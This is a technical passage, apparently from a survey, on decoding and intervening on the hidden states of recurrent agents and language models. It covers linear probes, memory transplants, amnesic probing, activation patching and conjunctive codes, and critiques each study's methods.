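The two measures give different results because a decoder can score well on overlap by marking many cells as free. A decoder that marked every cell as free would have an overlap equal to the share of cells that are actually free, but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The untrained network's scores are close to this pattern. The trained agent has the higher balanced accuracy, but 61.8% still indicates a poor map. Wijmans and colleagues concluded that there was no convincing evidence either way. They suggest that maps emerged in blind agents because they had no easier way to solve the task, whereas a camera shows an agent the nearby walls at every step.

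The blind agents' scores have the same weakness. Depending on how much of the area was free, an overlap of 32.5% could be well above or below the score of a map that marked every cell free. The comparison with the untrained network holds, but the overlap alone does not show how accurate the maps were. The overlaps of blind and sighted agents also cannot be compared directly, because they come from different sets of houses.

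### Transplanting a memory into a second agent

Wijmans and colleagues also tested what the memory contains without using the map decoder. After a blind agent had travelled from a start S to a target T, they copied its final memory into a second blind agent, which had the same architecture and was trained to use such memories. They then had this agent travel from S to T as well. If the first agent's memory contained useful information about the house, the second agent should find a shorter route.

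They measured efficiency by success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(d_i,\, l_i)}$$

where S_i is 1 if the agent reached the target in episode i and 0 otherwise, d_i is the length of the shortest route, and l_i is the length of the route taken. The first agents scored 62.9% and the second agents 85.0%.

Only part of this 22-point gain came from the transplanted memory. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 72%, which is 13 points lower than those with a transplant but still well above the first agents' 62.9%. They beat the first agents partly because the experimenters had to leave out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent never reached the target. Leaving out the same episodes would raise the first agents' score to about 66%. The 13 points are therefore the better estimate of what the memory contributed.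 A memory from an untrained network that had followed the same path gave no advantage over an empty one.

The transplant helped equally when the second agent had to travel from T back to S. This is evidence that the memory is not a list of actions to repeat, since such a list would be of little use in reverse. The second agents also left the first agents' paths. When the first agent had taken an inefficient route, the second agent was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of that route when going from S to T, and 0.55 metres on the way back. These are modest shortcuts for an agent 20 centimetres wide. Second agents could still often complete trips of up to about five metres with their position and heading readings set to zero.

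This is stronger evidence than the decoded maps, because it has good controls and measures how useful the information is for navigation. But it does not prove that the memory is a map, since knowing the positions of a few corners might produce the same gains. The second agent is also in effect another decoder, because it learned to read the memory through its own training. Its success shows that the information is available, but not how the first agent used it.

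### Past positions and forgotten detours

Wijmans and colleagues also trained nonlinear decoders to find where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier, relative to its current position. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when they gave the decoder a memory from another episode.

That control removes everything specific to the episode, including the current position and the goal's location. A decoder could guess the earlier position reasonably well from those two alone, because an agent making steady progress was probably somewhere between its start and its current position. A decoder that received only the current observation would be a stricter comparison.

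The decoders located positions on detours less accurately than other positions equally far in the past. Wijmans and colleagues identified the detours by hand, marking every stretch of path in 216 episodes that roughly formed a loop. About 62% of the episodes contained at least one loop, and the loops lasted 101 steps on average. They concluded that agents forget detours and keep only what helps them reach the goal.

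Forgetting is a plausible explanation, but there are others. The decoder may have learned that agents usually make progress, and so placed the agent on a direct route whenever the memory was ambiguous. The error measure also divides the distance between the true and decoded positions by the agent's net displacement since then. That displacement can be small after a loop, which inflates the error.

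The transplant results do not show whether the transferred memory included the detours. The second agents skipped most of them, but their training rewarded short routes, so they would have done this even with a perfect memory of the detours.

Decoders for future positions beat chance at 10 steps ahead. At longer range, their relative error was worse than chance, mostly because they failed to predict when the agent would turn back. Wijmans and colleagues note that this is expected, since an agent that could foresee a dead end would not walk into it.

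### Agents trained to report their position

Unlike the blind agents, which received their coordinates at every step, agents in ForageWorld are not told where they are. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues built this simulated world of 96 by 96 cells to resemble animal foraging in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025). An agent sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it and must find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The layout changes with every episode, and the agent always starts in the centre. It has to keep track of its own movements to know where it is.

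The agent's memory is a GRU with 512 units. For each interval Δ, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a ridge decoder to predict where the agent had been Δ steps earlier, or would be Δ steps later, in coordinates with fixed axes. These decoders beat chance for intervals of up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. A decoder for egocentric position, measured relative to the direction the agent faces, stayed at chance. The researchers interpret these results as evidence that a network without an explicit model of the world can develop long-range memory and planning.

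However, the standard agents in this study also learned to report their position. Besides the policy and value heads, the network had a small third head that produced an estimate of the agent's position relative to its start. Training added the term

$$0.025\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert^2$$

to the quantity it minimised, where p_t is the true position and p̂_t the estimate. The researchers chose the weight of 0.025 after trying several values, partly for how well the network then encoded position.

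Without this term, the decoders performed at chance. The result therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the headline finding, namely that a GRU encodes its position in a linearly decodable form when it is trained to report that position and given the true answer at every step. The study does demonstrate memory without a built-in model of the world, but the survival reward alone did not produce the spatial code.

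The extra training also makes the preference for fixed axes unsurprising, because those were the coordinates the network had to report. The failure of the egocentric decoder has a second possible explanation. If θ is the agent's heading, its position along the direction it faces is

$$x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta$$

which multiplies position by functions of heading. A hidden state could encode x, y and θ perfectly in separate parts, and a linear decoder would still be unable to form these products. Chance performance therefore shows only that no combined signal was linearly decodable.

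The agents without the extra term survived less well than those with it in the large world but about as well in smaller ones, and their movements looked much the same. Either they relied on spatial information that a linear decoder could not read, or they needed less of it than one might expect.

The claim about the past and the future has a further problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared the decoders' errors with the agent's average displacement over the same interval, which is roughly the error from answering with the current position. That sounds like a fair test of whether the network contains more than the current position, but the current position alone can beat it. Suppose that position along one axis varies around the centre with variance σ², and that positions Δ steps apart have correlation ρ. Answering with the current position p_t gives an average squared error of

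$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

while answering with ρp_t, a point slightly nearer the centre, gives

$$\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$$

The second error is always smaller when ρ is below 1, by 25% at ρ = 0.5. It is smaller because an agent near the edge of the world has probably come from nearer the centre and will probably return there. The same calculation applies to past and future, so a network that encoded only its current position would appear to remember past positions and plan future ones. A decoder trained on the true current position would be the right baseline.

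### Position in a navigating drone

Similar reasoning applies to the simulated drone of Conrad and colleagues (October 2026). They fitted ridge decoders to the 64-unit hidden state of the drone's policy network and tested them on separate episodes. Their score equals R² when the errors average zero.

| Variable | Now | 10 steps earlier | 30 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone's position | 0.80–0.86 | 0.72–0.84 | 0.55–0.64 |
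| Distance to the nearest aircraft | 0.72 | 0.72–0.84 | 0.55–0.64 |

The study gives a single range for both variables at each earlier time.

The drone's observations include its distance from each boundary of the flight area, so the score for current position is not evidence of memory. The scores for earlier positions are weak evidence too, because the drone doesn't move far in the time they cover. It flies at 1.5 metres per second and a step lasts a tenth of a second, so in ten steps it moves at most 1.5 metres, in an area 20 metres across. If its positions are spread evenly over the area, using the current position as the prediction would give an R² of about 0.97 for ten steps earlier and at least 0.70 for thirty, both higher than the decoders' scores.

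The distance to other aircraft is a better test, because those readings arrive only every few steps and sometimes disappear. Even so, the comparison needs a decoder trained on a few recent observations. The strongest evidence of memory in this study is behavioural, because the network without memory could barely perform the task.

### Remembered cues and rules

A cue that disappears after the first step avoids many of these difficulties, because later observations don't reveal it. *ALER*, also from October 2026, reports detailed decoding results from T-mazes. Its agent combines a 256-unit LSTM with a ten-slot memory. At every step, the network writes to the slots and reads from them, and the policy receives a mixture of the LSTM's hidden state and the slot reading. The LSTM receives only observations, so its hidden state works like that of an ordinary recurrent agent.

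The runes in the Rune T-Maze change the rule. An Invert rune reverses the turn the agent must make, a SkipNext rune cancels the next rune, and a RepeatPrev rune repeats the last rune that took effect. If we write the cue as c = ±1 and the rule as v = ±1, with v = −1 meaning inverted, the required turn is the product cv.

The researchers fitted linear decoders to hidden states recorded at the junction. The table shows the decoders' balanced accuracy. For the required turn, it also shows the baseline score a decoder could achieve from the cue alone, which follows from how often each rune appears.

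| Decoded from the hidden state | Maze with Invert only | Maze with all three runes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cue | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Whether the rule is inverted | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Whether the next rune will be skipped | – | 0.64 |
| Required turn | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Required turn, from the cue alone | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The baseline of 0.80 is high because the Invert rune appears in 80% of episodes, so the correct turn is usually the opposite of the cue. A score of 1.00 is still clearly better, and the network must have already combined the cue and the rule for a linear decoder to reach it. If the hidden state encoded them only separately, the decoder would fail because no weighted sum of c and v can recover their product.

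The lower scores in the harder maze are more difficult to interpret. The agents chose the correct turn in almost all of 300 evaluation episodes, so the mixture that reaches the policy must encode that turn. Yet a linear decoder on this mixture scored only 0.64. One reason may be that the policy head has two hidden layers and can use codes that a linear decoder cannot. Another may be that each agent contributed only 128 episodes with one junction each, which left about 96 examples to fit a decoder on 256 units and 32 to test it.

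When the researchers used only successful episodes, the score for the required turn rose to 0.87 for the hidden state and 0.89 for the mixture. Such a large rise is odd if the agents almost never failed, but there were only 32 test episodes, so each one changes the score by about 0.03.

In *ALER*, linear decoders on the agent's slots found the cue (0.85) but little about the rule (0.59 for inversion and 0.47 for skipping). The LSTM's hidden state encoded the cue even more clearly than the slots did. The LSTM appears to contain both the cue and the state of the rule, although the paper suggests that the agent keeps the cue in the slots and the state of the rule in the LSTM.

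### Codes that change with time

All these scores come from decoders fitted to particular sets of hidden states. A variable can remain decodable throughout an episode even though the pattern of activity that encodes it keeps changing. To test for this, the experimenter compares a fixed decoder, which is fitted at one time and applied unchanged at others, with a refitted decoder, which is trained afresh at each time.

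Suppose a cue s is +1 or −1, and two units carry it as

$$h_t = s\,(\cos\omega t,\ \sin\omega t)$$

The pattern rotates by an angle ω at each step but never weakens, so the information about the cue is preserved, and a decoder refitted at each step identifies the cue perfectly. A decoder fitted only at t = 0 uses the first unit, whose activity is s cos ωt. After a quarter turn that activity is zero, and the decoder performs at chance. After half a turn its sign has reversed, and the decoder is wrong every time.

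*ALER* tests decoders in the Endless T-Maze, where the agent walks through a series of corridors and a new cue at the start of each replaces the old one. It fits decoders at junctions in mazes with corridors of length 20, then applies them in mazes with corridors of length 50. It also fits new decoders at length 50.

| Decoded from the hidden state at length 50 | Fixed decoder, from length 20 | Refitted decoder |
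|---|---|---|
| Current corridor's cue | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Previous corridor's cue | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The refitted decoder shows that the agent still holds information about the previous cue, although the fixed decoder alone would suggest that the agent had forgotten it. A correlation between successive cues does not explain the refitted decoder's high score, because separate decoders fitted for each value of the current cue still reached 0.99. With shuffled labels, the score was 0.48.

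The difference between the two cues has a plausible explanation, though the study did not test it. The policy has to read the current cue after delays of many different lengths, always with the same weights, so training favours a code that stays the same over time. The agent no longer needs the previous cue, so training does not favour a stable code for it.

A score near 0.5 could mean that the pattern has rotated, but the longer delay may also have shifted the overall level of activity, so that every hidden state falls on the same side of the decoder's threshold. Balanced accuracy would then be 0.5 even if the two cues still differed in the same direction. The researchers kept the standardisation from length 20, which would not have corrected such a shift. Refitting only the threshold would distinguish the two cases.

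The trace of the previous cue may also be very faint. As in the basic corridor task, little else varies between junctions once the current cue is held constant, so a decoder can pick up even a tiny difference. The score of 0.99 shows that a trace survives, but not how large it is. Decoding from an untrained LSTM in the same maze would show how much of the trace is due to training.

A code that changes with elapsed time is a kind of joint code, because the cue's effect on activity depends on how long ago the cue appeared.

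The ForageWorld decoders provide some evidence of a stable position code. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted them to the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest, so the decoders would have scored badly if the code had changed over the episode. However, because they were fitted to part of every test episode, they could have relied on local landmarks. The researchers varied the number of worlds in the data to check for this, but holding out entire episodes would be safer. With this split, the chance-level scores for agents without position training could mean either that those agents had no position code or that their code drifted during the episode.

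Conrad and colleagues studied interruptions in which a supervisor took over the drone's steering, typically for 10 or 20 steps, while the policy network kept updating its hidden state. Decoders fitted to uninterrupted flights performed worse on the hidden states that followed. Again, this could mean that the network had lost information or that it now encoded the same information differently.

The researchers estimated how much error came from the change of code and subtracted it. As a second check, they fitted a new decoder to the interrupted flights. After the subtraction, most variables were still harder to decode than in matched uninterrupted flights. The losses were largest for the drone's next action and for past events, and smaller for current conditions, which new observations can help to restore.

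They also transplanted the altered memory by copying the interrupted drone's hidden state and cell state into the matched, uninterrupted drone at the moment when the supervisor would have handed back control. They left the second drone's position and current observation unchanged. Later collisions rose by 4.6%, so the altered memory was harmful even without the change of course that the interruption had caused. But because the transplant replaced the whole memory, it does not show which of the decodable variables caused the increase.

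## Whether the agent uses what can be decoded

A decoder's score measures how well a variable can be read from the hidden state, but whether the agent uses that variable depends on the rest of the network. To find out, an experimenter has to change the hidden state and see what the agent does next.

### A stored cue that does nothing

Suppose unit 1 of the corridor agent becomes +1 after a right cue and −1 after a left one, and a connection from the unit to itself preserves that value until the episode ends. The unit's weights to every other unit, the policy head and the value head are zero. A decoder can identify the cue from unit 1 at every position, but changing the unit's value never changes the agent's actions.

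The agent may still turn correctly, because other units can hold a second copy of the cue that does reach the policy. Its behaviour then depends on the cue but not on unit 1. A decoder trained on all the units may even rely mostly on unit 1, if unit 1's copy is less noisy.

Weights of exactly zero are rare, but directions without influence are common. If 64 units feed a linear policy head with three actions, at least 61 independent directions in the hidden state have no effect on the current action. A change along one of them can still matter later, because the recurrent weights U turn it into other directions. In a network without a squashing function, a change v becomes U^k v after k steps, so it never affects an action if

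$$W_\pi U^k v = 0 \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

Gated networks have no such simple test. The experimenter has to edit the state and then run the agent until it reaches the point where the variable should matter, which is the junction for a cue edited at position 5.

Ordinary training can lead an agent to encode information that has no effect on its actions. If the corridor agent encodes position only for its value estimates, which it doesn't use to choose actions, a decoder will recover position, but erasing that information won't change the agent's route.

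A decoder sometimes identifies the cue correctly in episodes where the agent turns the wrong way. The network's output may still contain the cue in these episodes, so the error doesn't show that the network lost it along the way. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Let the cue z be 0 or 1, and let the scores of two actions be 0 and z − 2. The first action always has the higher score, so the agent is wrong whenever z = 1. But the second score is −2 when z = 0 and −1 when z = 1, so the cue can be recovered exactly from the output.

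### Influence despite a low decoding score

A network can also use information that is hard to decode linearly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, to count up to ten shapes. In the middle layers, linear decoders recovered the count only weakly from patches that contained shapes. But when Huang and Chang copied the activity of one such patch from an image with two shapes into the same patch of an image with one, the network's answer changed from one to two. In the final layers, decoders on these patches exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying the activity no longer changed the answer.

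The decoders had only about 750 training images for patches described by 768 numbers each, which may have lowered the middle-layer scores. A linear decoder more clearly missed stored information in the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, where it recovered just 1% of the sequences the networks stored.

### Removing a variable

Amnesic probing removes the information that a linear decoder can find and measures how much the network's performance suffers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Amnesic Probing*. The experimenter first trains a linear decoder with weights w, then subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along w:

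$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

A new decoder may still find the variable in other directions. The experimenter therefore trains one on the altered states, removes its direction, and repeats until new decoders do no better than always guessing the most common category. The rest of the network then runs on the altered states. As a control, the experimenter removes the same number of random directions.

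Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. BERT is not recurrent, but the same steps apply to a hidden state. The table shows their results in percent. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Variable | Decoder accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
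| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not hurt performance. Across the six variables, decoder accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt performance, although six data points could reveal only a very strong correlation. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence that BERT uses them, because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states, and removing almost any 738 would ruin performance.

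The finding about phrase boundaries also depends on whether the input includes the word BERT has to predict, as it did in these tests. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start or end lowered BERT's score by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

If removing a variable leaves behaviour unchanged, the agent may not use it. Alternatively, the network may have used the variable at an earlier stage, or the removal may have left a nonlinear trace that the network can still use. An LSTM can also restore the cue from its cell state if the experimenter edits only h_t, and a new observation can restore a visible variable one step later. The test must also include a moment when the variable matters, which for the cue is the junction.

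If performance falls, the removal may have destroyed other information too. In the corridor, erasing position also erases most information about elapsed time. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the network the correct labels back and retraining its output layer. Performance recovered for every variable except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%.

The repeated removal is imprecise. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that two alternatives are more targeted. Mean projection, the simpler one, removes the difference between the categories' average states, which is a single direction when there are two categories. Elazar and colleagues removed 36 directions for the start of a phrase, which has two categories. Removing the single direction gives both categories the same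 average, so a linear decoder fitted by least squares can do no better than a constant guess.

### Shifting the state

A shift changes a variable to another value, which allows a more specific prediction about behaviour. To switch the agent's cue at position 5, the experimenter adds a multiple of some direction d,

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

and checks whether the agent now turns the other way at the junction. The shift should work from left to right and from right to left, since a damaged agent might always turn to the same side.

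The decoder's weights are an obvious choice for d, but they can be a poor one. Suppose the cue c is ±1, n is unrelated activity, and two units contain

$$h_1 = c + n, \qquad h_2 = n$$

The best decoder computes h₁ − h₂, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to a state with c = −1 changes the cue to +1, but it also lowers n by 1, which disturbs anything the agent uses n for. Adding the difference between the average states after the two cues, (2, 0), changes only the cue.

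Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured a similar mismatch in a language model that had to answer "true" or "false". They described its activity as a combination of 16,384 learned features and ranked these features twice, once by their alignment with a truth decoder's weights and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the decoder and 1% for random features.

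The 27% figure overstates the contrast because Tiwari and colleagues chose the first group partly for its effect on the answer. When they ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%.

When a shift has no effect, it may have been too small, or it may have changed one copy of the variable while the agent used another. A successful shift is also inconclusive. Ravulapalli and Chadha corrected 174 of 271 errors in a language model by shifting its state towards the answer that a decoder had found, while random shifts of the same size corrected 21. They point out that this result does not show that the unmodified model uses the direction of the shift.

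### Swapping states between episodes

The experimenter can also take the new state from another episode instead of calculating it. They record the hidden state at position 5 after a right cue, pause a second episode at position 5 after a left cue, replace its hidden state with the recorded one, and let the agent continue. With an LSTM, they also copy the cell state. This is called activation patching, and Conrad and colleagues applied it to a drone's whole memory in their transplants.

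A swap of the whole memory has a limited purpose. If the hidden state is the agent's only memory, and both episodes look the same from position 5 onwards, the agent must now turn right. The test can confirm that the memory is in the hidden state, but it cannot locate the cue within it. For that, the experimenter swaps only the part along chosen directions:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

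Here P keeps only the component along those directions. The two episodes should differ only in the cue, because if the source state came from position 9, the swap could change the agent's position code along with the cue.

According to Barez and colleagues, removal tests whether the information is necessary for the behaviour, while patching tests whether it is sufficient to produce it. If swapping only part of the state has no effect, the chosen directions may have missed the code the network uses, or the old cue in the rest of the state may still have determined the behaviour.

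### States the network never produces

Each of these edits can create a hidden state that never occurs in normal operation. Removing a cue coded as ±1 sets the coded value to zero, which neither cue produces, and the network's response to zero may reveal little about how it normally works. A large shift can push a unit far beyond its usual activity.

Swaps have the same problem even though both original states are normal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple example. Suppose normal states fill a disc of radius r around zero. Taking the first coordinate from the state (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

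$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

The same thing eventually happens with any region of normal states that is not a box aligned with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also found abnormal states after three common kinds of edit in trained networks.

Some abnormal states are harmless, because they differ from normal ones only in directions that have no effect on the output. Others activate a part of the network that is usually inactive. Suppose an agent's score for turning right is

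$$h_1 + 10\,\max(0,\ h_2 - 3)$$

and h₂ never exceeds 2 in normal operation. The agent's turn then never depends on h₂. But an experimenter who suspects that h₂ stores the cue, and raises it to 4, will see the agent turn right as predicted.

One check is to measure how far an edited state lies from normal ones, relative to their usual variation. With μ as the mean of the normal states and Σ as their covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance is

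$$D = \sqrt{(h' - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h' - \mu)}$$

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags states with D above 2 by default. This threshold is too low for typical hidden states, because the average of D² over normal states equals the number of units. In a 64-unit network, an ordinary state has a D of about 8. A threshold based on normal states not used to estimate μ and Σ would be better, but D would still miss gaps in the middle of the distribution. For example, if left and right cues are equally common, a cue value of zero lies exactly at the mean, even if that value never occurs.

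### Editing plans in Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board, so it uses its recurrent network mainly to compute rather than remember what it can't see. The network has three LSTM layers, each updated three times per step, and each layer's cell state has 32 numbers for every square of the board.

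In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear decoders on the 32 numbers at a square. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. Both could also predict "never". These decoders did far better than decoders trained on the board itself, and their predictions across the board usually formed connected routes, which Bush and colleagues interpret as the agent's plan.

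To test whether the plan guides the agent, they designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long route to the same goal. At every step, they added the decoder's weights for "never" to the cell state at each square of the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or box had moved that way. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent then solved the level by the long route. The random edits used vectors of similar size.

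| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random edits often worked too, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent. Their success varied greatly between random vectors. The box edits in layer 3 are therefore the clearest evidence that the agent uses the decoded directions.

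Another experiment makes damage an unlikely explanation. In 200 further levels, the agent always failed because it pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor it still needed to enter. Edits that represented the agent stepping into the corridor, or the box moving aside, let the agent solve levels it had failed. In layer 2, edits to the agent's direction were highly successful, but edits to the box's direction did no better than random ones. But box edits in the same layer had worked in the levels with two routes, so their failure here does not show that the agent never uses that code.

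Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of the same design in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, using difficult levels from a standard collection. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that raises the decoder's score for a chosen direction, p · h, to a target α:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

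Taufeeque and colleagues leave the score unchanged if it is already high enough. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The next table compares each decoder's accuracy, measured by F1 (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms), with how often the agent's action followed the edit. For the best case, they tried three alternatives and counted a success if any of them worked.

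| Decoded variable | Decoder's F1 | Edits followed, average | Edits followed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues report the best case because the agent tended not to follow edits that would have left a box stuck. But counting the best of three tries raises the success rate whatever the reason for the failures. If each try had an independent 7.1% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 19.8% of the time, close to the 20.7% in the table. The same calculation gives 15.6% for the next box, 13.2% for the next target and 87.0% for the direction of a box. The best-case figures therefore add little evidence beyond the averages.

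Decoders for the next box and for the agent's direction had similar F1 scores, and edits to either variable had little effect. By contrast, edits to the agent's direction succeeded more than 90% of the time in the levels built by Bush and colleagues. Those levels offered a ready alternative to the short route, and the edits covered that whole route. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square and suggest that the other squares still contained the old plan. The agent's path may also follow from the planned box movements, in which case editing the decoded path would leave its cause intact. The 7.1% result therefore does not prove that the agent ignores this code.

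### Injecting the memory of a solved maze

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, transferred the result of an agent's exploration to the start of a new run. A GRU agent moved through 10-by-10-cell mazes and saw only the 3-by-3 cells around it. When it reached the goal, it returned to the start but kept its hidden state. It typically explored for about 250 steps before settling into a stable route, and its hidden state then repeated the same closed loop.

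The researchers started the agent with a hidden state from this loop instead of the usual empty memory. The most common time to reach a stable route fell from about 250 steps to about 50.

They then tested which parts of the state mattered. They had used canonical correlation analysis, a method for finding matching directions in two sets of data, to identify the directions in the hidden state that correlated most strongly with the shape of the agent's routes. When they kept the state's values along those directions and replaced the rest with random noise, the peak stayed at about 50 steps. When they instead replaced the values along those directions and kept the rest, the peak returned to about 250.

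Noise in the top directions might have slowed the agent only by producing an abnormal state, but noise in all the other directions did not slow it. The information that shortened the search therefore appears to lie almost entirely in the top directions. However, the experiment covers only one type of agent in one task, and it does not separate the route's length, its direction and the location of the goal. The other directions may also matter for behaviour the experiment did not test, such as learning a new maze.

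### Tracking place and controlling stops

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* uses a track task in which nothing marks the reward zone on half the trials, so the agent must estimate its location by adding up its movements to know where to stop. The main example is a simple recurrent network with 512 units. The network's activity along its two largest principal components, the directions in which the activity varies most, traces a curve that closely follows the agent's location.

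The researchers fixed these two components at chosen values while the agent moved, which showed that the location code influences stopping. The agent didn't stop anywhere when the values were ones that normally occur far from the reward zone, but it stopped all along the track when they came from the zone or just before it. Even on trials with a visible cue, it responded to the cue only when the fixed values corresponded to places near the zone.

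A good location code was not enough for good performance, though. The first four components were enough to track location, but the agent needed fifteen to collect more than 99% of rewards. The sixth component accounted for only 4.1% of the variance. Fixing it at zero had little effect on how well location could be decoded, but cut the reward on unmarked trials by 93%. An abnormal state is less likely to explain this drop, because overall activity stayed on its usual curve and single units stayed within their usual range, but the combinations of activity across units could still have been unusual.

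Single units showed a similar mismatch. The researchers silenced each unit's output to the rest of the recurrent network, left its connections to the output layers intact, and measured how far the agent's most likely stopping point moved. Among units whose activity closely followed location, some had little influence on stopping and others had a large influence. Changing the output of fewer than 2% of units, chosen for their influence, predictably moved the stopping point. The researchers had to change more units when they chose them by their contribution to the main components.

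A unit with a low influence score may still be important. Silencing one unit may have little effect if others carry the same signal, and this test also leaves out any influence the unit has directly through the output layers. The same limits apply when experimenters silence single units tuned to elapsed time.

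## What distinguishes a conjunctive code from separate codes

Even if interventions confirm that the corridor agent uses both its position and the remembered cue, its code for them could be separate or conjunctive. The code is conjunctive if the effect of the cue changes with position, and separate otherwise.

### The additive parts and the interaction

Let r(x, y) be the average hidden state at position x after cue y, a vector with one entry for each unit. If all combinations of position and cue have equal weight, we can write it as a sum of four parts:

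$$r(x,y) = m + a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)$$

The first part, m, is the average activity over all combinations of position and cue. The position part a(x) is the average activity at position x over both cues, minus m. The cue part b(y) is the average activity after cue y over all positions, minus m. The interaction c(x, y) is the activity that remains after subtracting the other three parts. Statisticians use the same decomposition in the analysis of variance.

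Here is the activity of one unit at two positions:

| | Left cue | Right cue |
|---|---|---|
| Position 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Position 8 | 4 | 6 |

Switching the cue from left to right adds 2 at both positions, so the interaction is zero. If the last entry were 10 instead of 6, the switch would add 2 at position 3 but 6 at position 8. The average would then be 4.5, the position part ±2.5, the cue part ±2 and the interaction ±1.

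A code is separate if c is zero for every combination, and conjunctive if c accounts for a substantial share of the variance in activity. The boundary between the two is not sharp, because c is rarely exactly zero in a trained network. Estimating c from noisy recordings also takes some care.

Under this definition, a(x) can have any shape. A unit's activity could rise and fall several times along the corridor, and the code would still be separate if the cue shifted the whole curve up or down by a fixed amount. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) uses a stricter definition, in which a representation is factorized only if the two variables also change the activity along perpendicular directions.

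### Two codes for the corridor

A simple separate code for the corridor has 12 units, one for each position and one for each cue. At position 5 after a right cue, the unit for position 5 and the unit for "right" have an activity of 1, and the rest have 0. An extreme conjunctive code has 20 units, one for each combination of position and cue, and only one is active at a time.

Position and cue can both be decoded perfectly from either code. In the 20-unit code, adding up the ten units for the right cue gives 1 after a right cue and 0 after a left one. Adding up the two units for position 5 likewise gives 1 when the agent is there and 0 when it is elsewhere. Decoding both variables successfully therefore doesn't show which code the agent uses.

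The codes differ in their number of dimensions, the independent directions in which the hidden state varies. The ten vectors a(x) sum to zero, so the position part takes up at most 10 − 1 = 9 dimensions, and the cue part takes up 2 − 1 = 1. A separate code therefore has at most 10 dimensions, and the 12-unit code has all 10. The interaction can add up to (10 − 1)(2 − 1) = 9 more, and the 20-unit code has all 19.

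The variance of the 20-unit code is 0.95, of which position contributes 0.45 (about 47%), the cue 0.05 (about 5%) and the interaction 0.45 (about 47%). Even when every combination of position and cue has its own unit, more than half the variance is additive, and the decoders for position and cue rely entirely on that part.

### What an interaction makes possible

There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to label the twenty combinations "yes" or "no". A linear decoder can learn all of them from the 20-unit code, but only 117,074, or about 11%, from the 12-unit code. In each of the others, the cue has opposite effects on the label at at least two positions. For example, the label might be "yes" at position 3 only after a right cue, and "yes" at position 8 only after a left cue. A linear decoder can't learn such a labeling from a separate code because switching the cue from left to right changes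 the decoder's output by the same amount at every position.

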